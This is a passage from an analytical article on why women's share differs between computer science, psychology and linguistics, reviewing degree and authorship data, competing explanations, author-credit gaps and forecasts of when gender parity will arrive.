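The last row comes from *Gender differences in research areas, methods and topics*, by Thelwall, Bailey and colleagues. They matched the first names of American authors to the 1990 census, then corrected the results because a hand check of 1,010 articles showed that the method overcounted women. Without the correction, the shares of women would be 29% in computer science, 56% in psychology and 57% to 59% in linguistics. They applied the same correction to every field, although computer science has more authors with Chinese names, so the exact shares are uncertain. The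 gap between computer science and psychology is 25 points with the correction and 27 without it.

The figures for graduates and authors also cover different generations. Many psychologists who published in 2017 had trained when their field had a higher share of men. But the gap between computer science and psychology graduates was already wide in the mid-1980s, when computing had its highest share of women. Women then earned 37% of American computer science degrees and about two thirds of psychology degrees. This gap of roughly 30 points is larger than the 25-point gap among first authors in 2017.

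The share of women in linguistics falls between those in computer science and psychology only for degrees. Among first authors, it is equal to or slightly higher than in psychology, and in the British research assessment it is well above psychology's in the unit that includes linguistics. A theory that puts linguistics halfway between the other two fields can therefore fit the data on students without fitting the data on authors.

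Women earned 48.6% of all American doctorates in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*. Their share was about 25 points lower than that in computer science and about 27 points higher in psychology, so an explanation of why women avoid computing would cover only about half of the gap between the two fields. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that over fifty years the subjects with mostly male students became somewhat less male, while those with mostly female students all became more female.

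The share of women also depends on how computing is defined. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* puts women at 39.8% of graduates in information, a neighbouring subject, and its *Doctoral Programs* puts them at 45.5% of new doctorates in that subject. A university that teaches much the same material in a school of information may attract nearly twice the share of women that a computer science department does.

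### The fall after 1984

Women's share of American computer science degrees rose during the subject's first boom. Campus Technology's *Women Lose Ground in IT, Computer Science* (2007) puts it at 36% in 1983. Poleg's *Women in Computer Science* reports that the share peaked at 37% in 1984, fell for two decades to below 18%, and recovered only to the low twenties by 2022. No other major field of study had a reversal this large.

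Women's share of computer science students has recovered slowly. In California, women's share of computer science degrees rose from nearly 16% in 2009–10 to about 23% in 2022–23, according to an analysis for CalMatters (2025). In a fixed group of American and Canadian departments, women's share of computer science students rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024. The next year, the number of women fell by 6% and the total number of students fell by 4.1%, so women's share probably fell again.

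Two common explanations of the fall start from events in the early 1980s. *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (Margolis and Fisher, 2002) describes how families bought the first home computers mainly for sons, so boys arrived at university with experience that lecturers began to take for granted. Some historians of computing point out that departments had more applicants than they could teach and responded with entry requirements and harsh first-year courses. Both accounts fit the timing, but neither has a good comparison group because the whole country went through the same changes at once.

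The fall in women's share of bachelor's degrees, often cited to explain why few women publish in computer science today, probably slowed the growth in their share of authors but did not reverse it. Women's share of authors in Misa's 13 ACM groups rose by about five points between 1980 and 2000, while their share of degrees was falling sharply. Their share of doctorates did not fall along with it either, and was about 20% in 2007. One reason is that many researchers took their first degrees in other countries. Campus Technology reported that foreign students earned 48% of the computing doctorates that American universities awarded to women in 2004. Foreign students still earn about half of new computer science doctorates, and 24% of them are women, compared with 25% of American residents.

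### Countries and groups with higher shares

Women are not a minority in computing everywhere. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Vivian Lagesen of a computing faculty in Malaysia, where women were more than half of the bachelor's students and most of the teaching staff, but about 40% of the postgraduates. The dean and every head of department were women. Lagesen's interviewees saw computing as safe indoor work and therefore suitable for women, which is nearly the opposite of its image in the United States. This was a qualitative study of one faculty, so it does not give a national figure.

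A study that Cheong and colleagues cite found many more men than women among Indian researchers in science and technology, but women and men differed less in their choice of broad field.

Within the United States, women's share of computer science degrees also varies by race and ethnicity. The Computing Research Association's counts for 2024–25 imply that women earned 19% of the degrees awarded to white residents, 21% of those awarded to Hispanic residents, 30% for Asian residents and 31% for Black residents. Part of this variation reflects who goes to university, because women greatly outnumber men among Black students, but that explains much less of the higher share among Asian students. All these groups studied the same subject in the same departments, so the 11-point difference between white and Asian graduates must come from differences in the students' families, schools or expectations.

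### Interest in people and in things

The interest explanation holds that women and men differ, on average, in what they like working with. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined the results of 47 interest questionnaires with 503,188 respondents. On a scale from working with people to working with things, the average man scored 0.93 standard deviations closer to the things end than the average woman. That is a large difference for psychology, but a randomly chosen woman would still score closer to the things end than a randomly chosen man about one time in four.

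A difference of this size can produce very lopsided fields. Suppose that interests follow a bell curve for each sex, and that a subject attracts only people whose interests are at least one standard deviation further towards things than the midpoint between the male and female averages. About 30% of men and 7% of women are beyond that point, so women would be 19% of the people attracted. A subject with the same cutoff on the people side would attract 81% women. The best argument for the theory is that these figures are close to women's shares of computer science and psychology graduates, and the calculation doesn't assume that anyone was turned away.

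The calculation also shows why the theory is hard to refute. Moving the cut-off can produce almost any share of women, so the theory can fit linguistics at either 58% or 73% women by treating it as slightly on the people side. It makes a real prediction only if someone rates the subjects first. Su and Rounds did this in a later study of 13 broad areas of science and technology, which Thelwall and colleagues summarise. How much an area involved people and how much it involved things were the two best predictors of its share of women, ahead of the abilities or mathematics it required. But these ratings could not account for how few women there were in computer science and engineering, or how many there were in medical services.

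Thelwall and colleagues tested the idea on 285,619 American journal articles from 2017. They sorted the articles into 285 narrow fields, compared women's and men's shares of first authors in each, and looked for words that one gender used more than the other. Women's articles were much more likely to mention mothers, children, education and interviews, while men's were much more likely to mention engine parts, physics and pure mathematics. The pattern also held within narrow fields, where women used words such as "interview", "qualitative" and "explore" more than men did, and men used "simulation", "measurement" and "model" more.

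The exceptions are numerous. The table converts the ratios that they report into women's share of first authors.

| Field | Women among first authors | Does interest in people or things predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary science | 60% | No, animals are neither |
| Linguistics | 49% to 52% | Partly, since language is human but much of the theory is formal |
| Literature | 42% | No, it is lower than linguistics |
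| Human-computer interaction | 35% | Yes, compared with the rest of computing |
| Surgery | 28% | No, it treats people |
| Political science and international relations | 24% | No, it is about people |
| Philosophy | 22% | No, it has no objects |
| Mathematics | 18% | No, it has no objects |
| Signal processing | 17% | Yes |

Thelwall and colleagues suggested that men are also drawn to abstraction and to subjects that concern power, and women to caring and to work with a visible social benefit. With these additions, the theory fits the table better, but the team proposed them after seeing the results, so they need testing on other data. The team had sorted words into themes about people or things wherever it could, which favours the theory, so the remaining exceptions are more convincing. As the team acknowledges, publications show what people work on, but not why.

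The theory correctly predicts that, among the computing fields in the data, human-computer interaction has the highest share of women and signal processing the lowest. Yet women are only 35% of first authors in human-computer interaction, even though it also studies people, whereas they are at least 42% in every branch of psychology in the same data. People evidently choose a discipline before they choose a topic, and many women who would have liked human-computer interaction may never have entered computing.

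Stuart Reges, who taught computer science at the University of Washington, made the interest argument in *Why Women Don't Code*, a 2018 essay in the magazine *Quillette*. He argued that women can program but less often want to, that universities had already removed most barriers, and that about 20% women in technology was probably the best anyone could achieve. The first claim is an interpretation of the evidence on interests. The 20% forecast looks too low so far, since women earned 25.1% of computer science degrees in the Taulbee departments in 2024–25, but that share is still much closer to 20% than to 50%.

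The fall in women's share in the United States from 37% to below 18% is a harder problem for the argument. If interests alone set that share, the average difference in interests between women and men would have had to roughly double in twenty years, which is unlikely. People's idea of what computing involved may have changed instead. A stable preference for working with people could then have led fewer women to choose computing once it became associated with lone young men and their machines.

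Defenders of the theory answer a similar question about Malaysia by saying that students choose secure jobs where incomes are low and can follow their interests only in rich countries. Thelwall and colleagues cite similar research by Maria Charles and Karen Bradley, who add that rich societies encourage people to treat a career as self-expression. On this explanation, interests are one influence among several, and a weak one wherever money matters more. It also doesn't explain where the interests come from, since people fill in the questionnaires as teenagers or adults, after years of learning which pursuits others expect of them.

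### Beliefs about talent, and mathematics scores

Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines*, proposed that women are less common in fields whose members think success takes an inborn gift rather than effort, because stereotypes associate brilliance with men more than with women. They surveyed 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 disciplines at American universities. Respondents rated how far they agreed, for example, that a top scholar in their discipline needs a special aptitude that cannot be taught. The researchers then compared each discipline's average rating with women's share of its new American doctorates.

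Disciplines that placed more weight on talent tended to have fewer women, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was −0.64 among the 12 disciplines in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and −0.62 among the 18 in the social sciences and humanities. The result for the social sciences and humanities favours the theory over explanations that apply only to technical subjects, because it covers philosophy and economics, which have few women but no laboratories. The team also tested three other explanations: how long people work, how selective the discipline is, and whether it calls for systematic thinking or for empathy. None of these predicted women's share once the model included beliefs about talent.

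A correlation of −0.60 means that the beliefs account for about 36% of the variation between disciplines, so other causes may also contribute. With 30 disciplines, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to −0.8.

Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn objected in a comment in *Science* the same year. They expanded the analysis to include the average scores of each discipline's prospective graduate students on the Graduate Record Examination, an American graduate admissions test. Disciplines whose students scored high in mathematics relative to verbal reasoning had fewer women, and beliefs about talent no longer significantly predicted the share of women. They argued that these beliefs had mostly reflected how mathematical a discipline is.

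Cimpian and Leslie replied that Ginther and Kahn's model included several test scores that were almost copies of one another. Overlap that strong makes a regression's estimates unstable and hides which predictors matter. In models without the overlap, beliefs about brilliance still predicted women's share. Both sides used the same 30 disciplines, and the more mathematical ones also tend to value brilliance more, so the data probably contain too little information to separate the two factors.

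The mathematics explanation fits computer science poorly. In 2013–14, according to figures that Thelwall and colleagues cite, women earned 29% of American doctorates in mathematics and statistics, 33% in the physical sciences and 21% in computing. If mathematics alone kept women away, mathematics should have had the smallest share. Among first authors, however, women's share is lower in mathematics (18%) than in computer science (23%), so the comparison depends on career stage. Computing degrees also did not become much more mathematical between 1984 and 2004, when women's share halved.

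The shortage of women in computer science need not mean that they lack mathematical ability. *Not Lack of Ability but More Choice* (2013), by Ming-Te Wang, Jacquelynne Eccles and Sarah Kenny, followed 1,490 American students from the end of school to the age of 33. Those who were strong in both mathematics and verbal skills were less likely to have a scientific or technical job than those who were strong in mathematics alone, and more of the first group were women. Some of them might choose linguistics, which rewards both abilities. That could help explain why women's share of doctorates in linguistics falls between their shares in computer science and psychology, though the study did not look at linguistics.

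Most of the evidence on talent beliefs compares disciplines, and a correlation between disciplines does not show why individuals choose a field. Women might avoid fields that prize brilliance, men might say their field requires brilliance because it flatters them, or something else, such as a subject's age or prestige, might explain both the belief and the shortage of women. Experiments on individuals help to distinguish between these explanations. In a study by Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017), five-year-old girls and boys were equally likely to link being "really, really smart" with their own gender, but by the age of six or seven girls were less likely than boys to do so, and less interested in a game for children who were really smart. This shows that the stereotype appears early and can affect a choice, but the study did not test whether it affects the choice of a computer science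 degree.

The survey treated each discipline as a whole, so it did not directly test whether the theory explains the pattern within computing. The theory correctly predicts few women in theoretical computer science, which is close to mathematics. It does not clearly explain why women are almost as scarce in computer systems and hardware, unless engineers who build processors also believe strongly in inborn talent.

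### Culture and early experience

*Why Are Some STEM Fields More Gender Balanced Than Others?* (Sapna Cheryan, Sianna Ziegler and colleagues, 2017) compares computer science, engineering and physics, where women are underrepresented, with biology, chemistry and mathematics, where they are well represented. It concludes that three differences explain most of the contrast. Computer science, engineering and physics have a more masculine culture, which makes women feel that they do not belong. Girls have less early experience of these subjects, because schools often leave them optional. Women are also less confident in their ability to do them, even when their skills are the same as men's.

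Experiments on individuals provide evidence for this explanation. In *Ambient Belonging* (2009), Cheryan and colleagues asked students in a room in a computer science building about their interest in the subject. When the room contained *Star Trek* posters and video games, women were much less interested than men. When it contained nature posters and phone books instead, the difference disappeared. The objects have nothing to do with the subject itself, so a dislike of working with things cannot explain the effect. But the students only stated their interest, so the experiment does not show whether such objects affect enrolment.

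At Carnegie Mellon University, where Margolis and Fisher worked, women's share of new computer science students rose from 7% to 42% between 1995 and 2000. The university had stopped giving weight to programming experience in admissions, created different entry points for beginners, and trained school teachers to recruit girls. This is strong evidence that a department's decisions can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that such changes would raise women's share nationally, because a famous university can fill its places with women who would otherwise have studied computing elsewhere. Women's share of American computer science degrees was still falling or flat in those years.

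Culture and experience also best explain change over time. Home computers and the image of the young male programmer both arrived in the early 1980s, just before women's share of computer science fell, and culture can differ between Malaysia and the United States in ways that people's basic interests probably do not. But Thelwall and colleagues observe that almost every academic field was once male-dominated. If a masculine culture keeps women out, something else must explain why psychology and biology lost theirs while computing kept it.

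The theory explains little about linguistics. Few schools teach it, so boys have no head start, and it has no strong masculine image. The theory would therefore predict a fairly even gender balance, which is right for authors but underestimates women's share of undergraduates. Using culture to explain differences between the sub-fields of computing can be circular. Human-computer interaction may have a friendlier culture than computer systems, but the usual evidence for this is that it has more women. A proper test would survey how people in each sub-field experience it, ideally including students who considered the area and chose another.

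### Hiring and prestige

Admissions decisions do not seem to lower women's share of computing doctoral students in the United States and Canada at present, at least in the totals. In the latest Taulbee survey, women were 23.8% of applicants to computing doctoral programmes and 26.4% of those who received offers. These totals include information programmes, which attract more women, so the small advantage could be due to a different mix of programmes among offers than among applications.

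According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, women made up 28.3% of assistant professors, 23.2% of associate professors and 20.3% of full professors in 2025. Women earned 25.0% of doctorates in the three computing subjects combined. In a fixed group of departments, women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025 as older professors retired.

Women are overrepresented in teaching. They make up 26.4% of all staff in the survey but hold 34.0% of the teaching professorships. They hold 22.5% of research posts outside the tenure track and make up 23.7% of staff on the tenure track, who have the most reason to publish. The same divide is wider in linguistics.

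In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016), Samuel Way, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset modelled who got which job among 2,659 tenure-track computer scientists in 205 North American departments. The strongest predictor was the prestige of the candidate's university relative to that of the hiring department, followed by the candidate's publications. Adding gender did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

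Hiring could still contribute to the gap despite that result. Women and men differed in their publications and in how often they had held postdoctoral posts, so gender could affect hiring indirectly through these differences. The model also included only people who got a job, so it could not detect a bias that kept women out altogether. Way and colleagues also found that highly ranked departments hired more women than expected, which seemed to leave fewer for the others. Such competition would affect which departments women joined, but not their share of the field.

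Women's share falls by ten percentage points between doctorates and tenure-track posts in linguistics, but rises by about three between doctorates and assistant professorships in computing. Hiring, or people's decisions about whether to apply, therefore narrows the gap between the two fields. These figures do not show that the process is fair in either field, because a department can treat candidates well or badly whatever the share of women in its field.

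### Attrition

The leaky pipeline, the most familiar explanation, in which women drop out at each stage, does not explain why computer science has fewer women than psychology. The difference in dropout between the two fields is too small to account for the gap and probably runs in the wrong direction. The leaky pipeline is a reasonable description of science as a whole, since Huang and colleagues traced most of the difference in total output between women and men to women's shorter careers.

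In Huang and colleagues' data, 10.8% of women and 9.0% of men stop publishing each year. After ten years at those rates, a group that began with 25% women would have 21%, and one that began with 60% would have 55%. Such losses matter to a field, but they are too small to explain the difference between the two groups. For a field to fall from 50% women to 25% in ten years, women would have to leave at about twice the men's rate, and in these data their rate is only a fifth higher.

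In *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty*, Katie Spoon, Nicholas LaBerge and colleagues (2023) used a census of 245,270 tenured and tenure-track professors at American universities that award doctorates. Women left at higher rates than men at every career age, and the difference was especially strong outside science and technology, at less prestigious universities and among tenured professors. Attrition of professors should thus reduce women's share more in the humanities and social sciences than in computing. In a survey of the same professors, women who left were more likely than men to feel pushed out, often because of the atmosphere at work.

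The Taulbee figures show no sign of unusual losses among doctoral students. Women are 25.0% of those enrolled in computer science doctorates and 23.6% of those who completed one in 2024–25. But these similar percentages could hide earlier losses, because about half of the new doctors came from abroad and could be replacing American women who left after their first degree. A study that followed individual students from the bachelor's degree onwards would show whether this is happening, and whether psychology's large losses are mostly graduates who become therapists. Of the new computing doctors whose jobs are known, 62% went into companies, where many also stop publishing.

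### Credit for work done

Author counts miss people who worked on the research but were not named on the paper. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) looked for these people in payroll records, which show who worked on each project. The records covered 128,859 people in 9,778 research teams at American universities from 2013 to 2016, and the study linked them to 39,426 journal articles and 7,675 patents.

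Women were 48% of the people in these teams but 35% of those named as an author or inventor at least once. About 12% of the women were named, compared with 21% of the men. Differences in the jobs they held account for a little under half of that gap. Nearly half of the women were research staff, who seldom become authors, compared with 29% of the men. Professors made up 11% of the women and 20% of the men.

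Ross and colleagues estimated each team member's chance of being named as an author on each article the team produced. The average chance was 3.18%, since most people in a large team do not work on most of its papers. Men's chance was 1.97 percentage points higher than women's before any adjustment. Adjusting for job title, days worked, date, field and team cut the gap by almost four fifths, to 0.42 points. After adjustment, women were 13% less likely to be named on an article and 58% less likely to be named on a patent.

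The 13% may understate unfairness because it is adjusted for job title. If a laboratory hires a woman as a technician and an equally qualified man as a researcher, the resulting gap appears in the model as a difference in jobs. The 13% may also overstate unfairness, because payroll records show how many days people worked, not what they contributed.

Ross and colleagues also surveyed published scientists, and 2,660 replied. Of these, 43% of women and 38% of men said that a team had left them off a paper they had contributed to. Among authors, women reported slightly more kinds of contribution to their latest paper than men did. Software was the only kind that men reported significantly more often (18% against 12%). This could matter in computing, where software is often the main product, but the result combines all fields. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists who received the survey replied,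 and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

The gap in credit varies between fields. After the adjustments, women were less likely to appear on articles in nine of 13 fields. Before the adjustments, women's share of actual authorships was 15.0 percentage points below their share of potential authorships in biology and 14.1 points below it in physical science. These two gaps are similar even though biology has many more women, but they partly reflect how many research staff each field employs.

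Even a large difference between computing and psychology in how often women are credited for their work would change the comparison only slightly. If women did 25% of the work in one field and 60% in another, and were 13% less likely than men to become authors in both, their shares of authorships would be 22.5% and 56.6%, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 34. If women lost credit only in the first field, the gap would be 37.5 points, and if they lost it only in the second, 31.6. An authorship count can therefore understate women's share of the work in a field by about three points, and the error in the gap between two fields is at most about the same size.

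The payroll data also represent computer science poorly. They cover only journal articles and people paid from grants at 20 universities, so they leave out company laboratories and the conferences where much of the field publishes. Companies may use different rules to decide who becomes an author, and the records that would show how they decide are private.

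## Forecasts of parity that differ by centuries

Published forecasts of when computer science will reach gender parity range from 2052 to the 2290s, and one method implies that many fields may never reach it. *The gender gap in science: How long until women are equally represented?* (2018), by the University of Melbourne biologists Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser, gives the latest date. The other forecasts come from Wang and colleagues, Elsevier, and Jemielniak and Wilamowski.

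| Forecast | What it covers | Starting share of women | Curve | Parity means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holman and colleagues | Computer science preprints on arXiv, to 2016 | Under 17% of authorships | S-curve that levels off at 50% | 45% | About 280 years |
| Wang and colleagues | 11.8 million computer science papers, to 2019 | Plotted, not stated | S-curve that levels off between 30% and 100% | 45% | About 2124 |
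| Elsevier | Mathematics, engineering and computer science together, to 2022 | 20% to 29% of people | "Current pace", no equation | Probably 40% | 2052 |
| Jemielniak and Wilamowski | Each field separately, journals only, to 2021 | From under 22% to over 50% of authorships | Growth that shrinks by a fixed ratio | 50% | Narrowing stops in about 25 years |

### 280 years

Holman and colleagues classified the gender of 35.5 million authorships in PubMed and about 1.1 million on arXiv, across 115 disciplines. The data for eight disciplines, including computer science, come from arXiv preprints, and the rest from journals in PubMed. Plantz's *Women are closing the participation gap in science, but slowly* reports that computer science had more than five men for every woman. Only quantitative finance had a lower share of women, according to Computerworld's *Gender parity in computer science could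 take 280 years*.

The team fitted this curve to women's share *p* in each discipline:

*p* = e^(0.5*rt*) / (2e^(0.5*rt*) + *c*)

Here *t* is the number of years since the start of 2000, *r* sets the steepness and *c* moves the curve earlier or later. As the exponential term grows, the effect of *c* shrinks and *p* approaches one half without reaching it. Holman and colleagues chose this shape because they expected fields to settle at parity rather than overshoot it. The 280 years are the time until women reach 45%, but Science News' *Closing the gender gap in some science fields* describes them as the time until there are equal numbers of men and women, which the curve never reaches.

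By the same equation, if women's share takes 280 years to rise from one in six to 45%, its measured growth in 2016 must have been only about 0.11 percentage points a year. A straight line at that speed would take about 250 years, so the S-curve adds little to the wait. The starting speed matters far more. In the European count in *Women in Science*, women's share of computer scientists rose by an average of 0.26 points a year from 1990 to 2023. At that speed, the same curve gives a wait of about 125 years.

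The speed of change estimated from arXiv may be unreliable. Posting there is voluntary, so the trend mixes changes in the field with changes in who posts. The team could identify the gender of only 61% of arXiv authors, compared with 73% in PubMed. It checked its figures against American surveys of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but only for PubMed disciplines.

Plantz reports a wait of about 60 years for parity in mathematics, another arXiv discipline. That requires women's share to grow by roughly half a percentage point a year, more than four times the rate for computer science. In the European count the two fields are much closer, at 0.34 and 0.26 points a year.

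Holman and colleagues give confidence intervals for their forecasts. They estimate that parity among last authors in physics is 258 years away, with an interval of 194 to 383 years. But they calculated the interval by resampling the data and refitting the same curve, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of curve.

### No parity this century

Wang and colleagues also used an S-curve and a 45% threshold, but they let the curve level off anywhere between 30% and 100% instead of assuming 50%. They based this range on trends in other fields. For each ceiling in that range, they transformed women's yearly share since 1970 so that an S-curve became a straight line, extended the transformed series with ARIMA (a standard way to forecast a series from its own past values), and transformed it back. They averaged 10,000 such runs.

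The average projection reaches 45% around 2124. The upper edge of the 95% interval reaches it in 2065, and the lower edge does not reach it within the projected period. This is partly a result of the method. If the ceilings were drawn evenly from the range, about one run in five had a ceiling below 45% and could never reach parity, whatever the data showed. Even with a ceiling of 90%, meaning that women eventually write 90% of papers, the forecast for reaching exactly half is around 2100.

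To justify the S-curve, they compared its fit with those of a straight line and an exponential. For computer science, the typical error was 4 percentage points for the S-curve, 10 for the line and 8 for the exponential. The line's error looks too large, because a freely fitted line cannot have a larger typical error than a flat line at the average. A steadily rising share would have to climb about 35 points for a flat line to miss it by 10, and women's share of computer science has not risen nearly that much since 1970. They may have constrained the line. In any case, a good fit to the early part of an S-curve is weak evidence of where it will level off.

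An earlier version of the study, which used a smaller set of 2.9 million papers and was covered in Axios' *Another century of gender inequality in computer science*, also put parity more than a century away. Wang and colleagues consider even 2124 optimistic because of the recent slowdown in their data. They also cite a forecast by Way and colleagues that parity in hiring computer science professors will come around 2075, and argue that parity among authors should come later because academic careers are long.

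### 2052

The press release *Latest Elsevier Gender Equality Study Reveals 20 Years Of Progress* gives 2052 as the year of parity in mathematics, engineering and computer science "at the current pace of change". It does not define parity or give the equation behind the forecast. The report's programme lead told the International Publishers Association that women's representation in research had reached the "parity zone" of 40% to 60%, so parity in the forecast probably means 40% women.

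A rough calculation supports that reading. If women made up 28% of researchers in the three fields in 2022, near the top of the range Elsevier's Mirit Eldor gave Technology Networks, their share would have to rise by a steady 0.4 percentage points a year to reach 40% by 2052, or 0.73 points a year to reach 50%. Women's share of all researchers rose by about 0.62 points a year between 2001 and 2022, and these three fields have been among the slowest to change. To reach 50%, women's share in these fields would therefore have to rise faster than it has in science as a whole.

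Grouping the three fields also makes the trend in computer science hard to see. Of the European researchers in these fields who had been publishing for ten years or less in 2023, 58% were engineers and 25% were computer scientists. If the worldwide mix is similar, the 2052 forecast mainly reflects engineering.

### A halt in about 25 years, and the exception

Jemielniak and Wilamowski measured growth in women's share in relative terms, so a rise from 20% to 22% counts as 10% growth. Averaged across fields, growth was 11.1% in 2001–2006, 10.5% in 2006–2011, 8.5% in 2011–2016 and 6.0% in 2016–2021. For each field, they assumed that growth in each five-year period is a fixed multiple *r* of growth in the period before. If *r* is below 1, growth fades towards zero and women's share settles at a ceiling, which may be far below half.

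Relative growth falls even when women's share rises by the same number of percentage points every year, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger share. If relative growth is 11.1% in the first period, constant gains would give 10.0%, 9.1% and 8.3% in the next three. Observed growth is clearly lower than this only in the last period, 2016–2021, so the evidence for a real slowdown depends heavily on those years.

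Computer science was an exception because women's share rose faster in the second decade (24.5%) than in the first (15.5%), and the fitted ratio was above 1. Neuroscience, health professions and nursing also had ratios above 1, but only computer science had a large difference between the decades.

The method is useless for long forecasts when the ratio is above 1. If women had 25% of computer science authorships in 2021 and relative growth kept rising as it did between the two decades, the next three decades would bring growth of 39%, 61% and 97%. Women's share would be 35% in 2031, 56% in 2041 and an impossible 110% in 2051. Jemielniak and Wilamowski warn readers to be very cautious about fields with the highest ratios. The halt they project in about 25 years is therefore not a forecast for computer science.

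The acceleration may not be real. In the European count, relative growth in computer science fell from 21% in 2000–2010 to 14% in 2010–2020, and Wang and colleagues also found a slowdown. In Jemielniak and Wilamowski's journal sample, new journals on the border with health or education could have raised women's share without much change in the rest of the field.

### One starting share, several curves

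The European figures can be projected with different curves. Women were 19.0% of computer scientists in 2023, and their share had been growing by 0.26 percentage points a year, or 1.3 points every five years. A straight-line projection adds 1.3 points every five years. The alternative starts with the same 1.3 points, which is relative growth of 6.8%, and then multiplies that growth rate by 0.8 every five years. That ratio is close to the average decline across fields in Jemielniak and Wilamowski's data.

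| Year | Straight line | Growth that shrinks by a fifth every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 2028 | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| 2033 | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| 2048 | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| 2073 | 32.0% | 25.6% |
| 2123 | 45.0% | 26.5% |

The straight-line forecast reaches 45% in a hundred years, while the other never exceeds 27%. After ten years they differ by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the error in inferring gender from names, so nobody could tell in 2033 which one the field was following.

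The result also depends on the ratio. With a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.8, women's share would level off at about 37%, and it would reach 45% only if the ratio were above roughly 0.92. Jemielniak and Wilamowski estimated each field's ratio from four growth figures, too few to distinguish 0.90 from 0.94 with any confidence.

Other curves with the same starting share and the same initial speed give these dates:

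| Curve | Reaches 40% | Reaches 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant relative growth | 2077 | 2086 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 2085 | 2097 |
| Straight line | 2104 | 2123 |
| S-curve that levels off at 50% | 2108 | 2145 |
| Growth that shrinks by a fifth every five years | Never | Never |

With these data, the choice of curve determines whether parity is ever reached, and the curves that reach it give dates about sixty years apart. A date of 2052 also requires a much faster starting rate of change and a higher starting share of women, and a date in the 2290s requires a much slower starting rate.

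### The forecasts against newer data

Holman and colleagues' curve implies a gain of about 0.8 points between 2016 and 2023. In Europe, women's share of computer scientists rose from 17.13% in 2015 to 19.00% in 2023, about 0.23 points a year, or twice the forecast rate. So far the 280-year forecast looks too pessimistic, although it covers authorships worldwide rather than people in Europe.

Almost all of that gain came before 2020, when the share was already 18.86%. The stall since then may be partly an artefact, because *Women in Science* includes only people with at least five papers. Many who began publishing after 2020 had not yet written that many, so the latest years leave out junior researchers, among whom women are better represented. Women's share also fell in six of the 14 disciplines between 2020 and 2023, which suggests a cause that is not specific to computing.

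Wang and colleagues forecast parity in 2124, almost the same year as the 2123 that a straight-line projection gives for Europe. The match is partly coincidence, since the populations and curves differ, but the newer data are consistent with their conclusion that parity will not come this century.

The 2052 forecast has been less accurate so far. From 2015 to 2023, women's share in Europe grew by 0.23 percentage points a year in computer science and engineering and by 0.09 in mathematics, well short of the 0.4 needed to reach even 40% by 2052. Elsevier's figures are worldwide, and growth may be faster outside Europe.

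In *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, women are 19.0% of 285,406 authors, the same as the European figure for 2023. The 19.0% pools more than thirty years of papers, so it gives no trend to compare with the forecasts.

### Who is entering the field

*Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) forecasts women's share of authors by following generations of researchers in each country instead of extending a curve. Assuming that the number of new authors stabilises, it forecasts that women will be 45% to 55% of authors by 2050 in most of its reference countries, though not in Germany or Japan. Those figures cover all fields together, so they do not apply to computer science.

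In the European data for 2023, women were 6.9% of computer scientists who had been publishing for 46 years or more, 16.2% of those with 31 to 35 years, and 20.0% of those with five years or less. If women remain 20% of new entrants, their share of the whole field will rise only from 19.0% to about 20% as older researchers retire. In medicine, women are 48.1% of all researchers and 56.6% of the newest, so generational change alone would take their share past half.

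The 20.0% comes from only 1,251 people, so it could be off by about two points, and it may be too low if women take longer to reach five papers. But even 25% among newcomers would be far from parity. A continued rise of 0.26 points a year therefore requires each new generation of computer scientists to have a higher share of women than the last. In Europe, the share of women in the newest group is only 0.3 points higher than among those with six to ten years of experience.

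Forecasts of parity also depend on whether women stay in the field. Jaramillo and colleagues found that the growth in women's share across fields came less from women staying on to senior levels than from people who had published in a single year or were in their first ten years, who accounted for most of it. If many of them leave, they raise the share in the years when they publish but add little to it later, so a curve fitted to the rise will predict parity too early.
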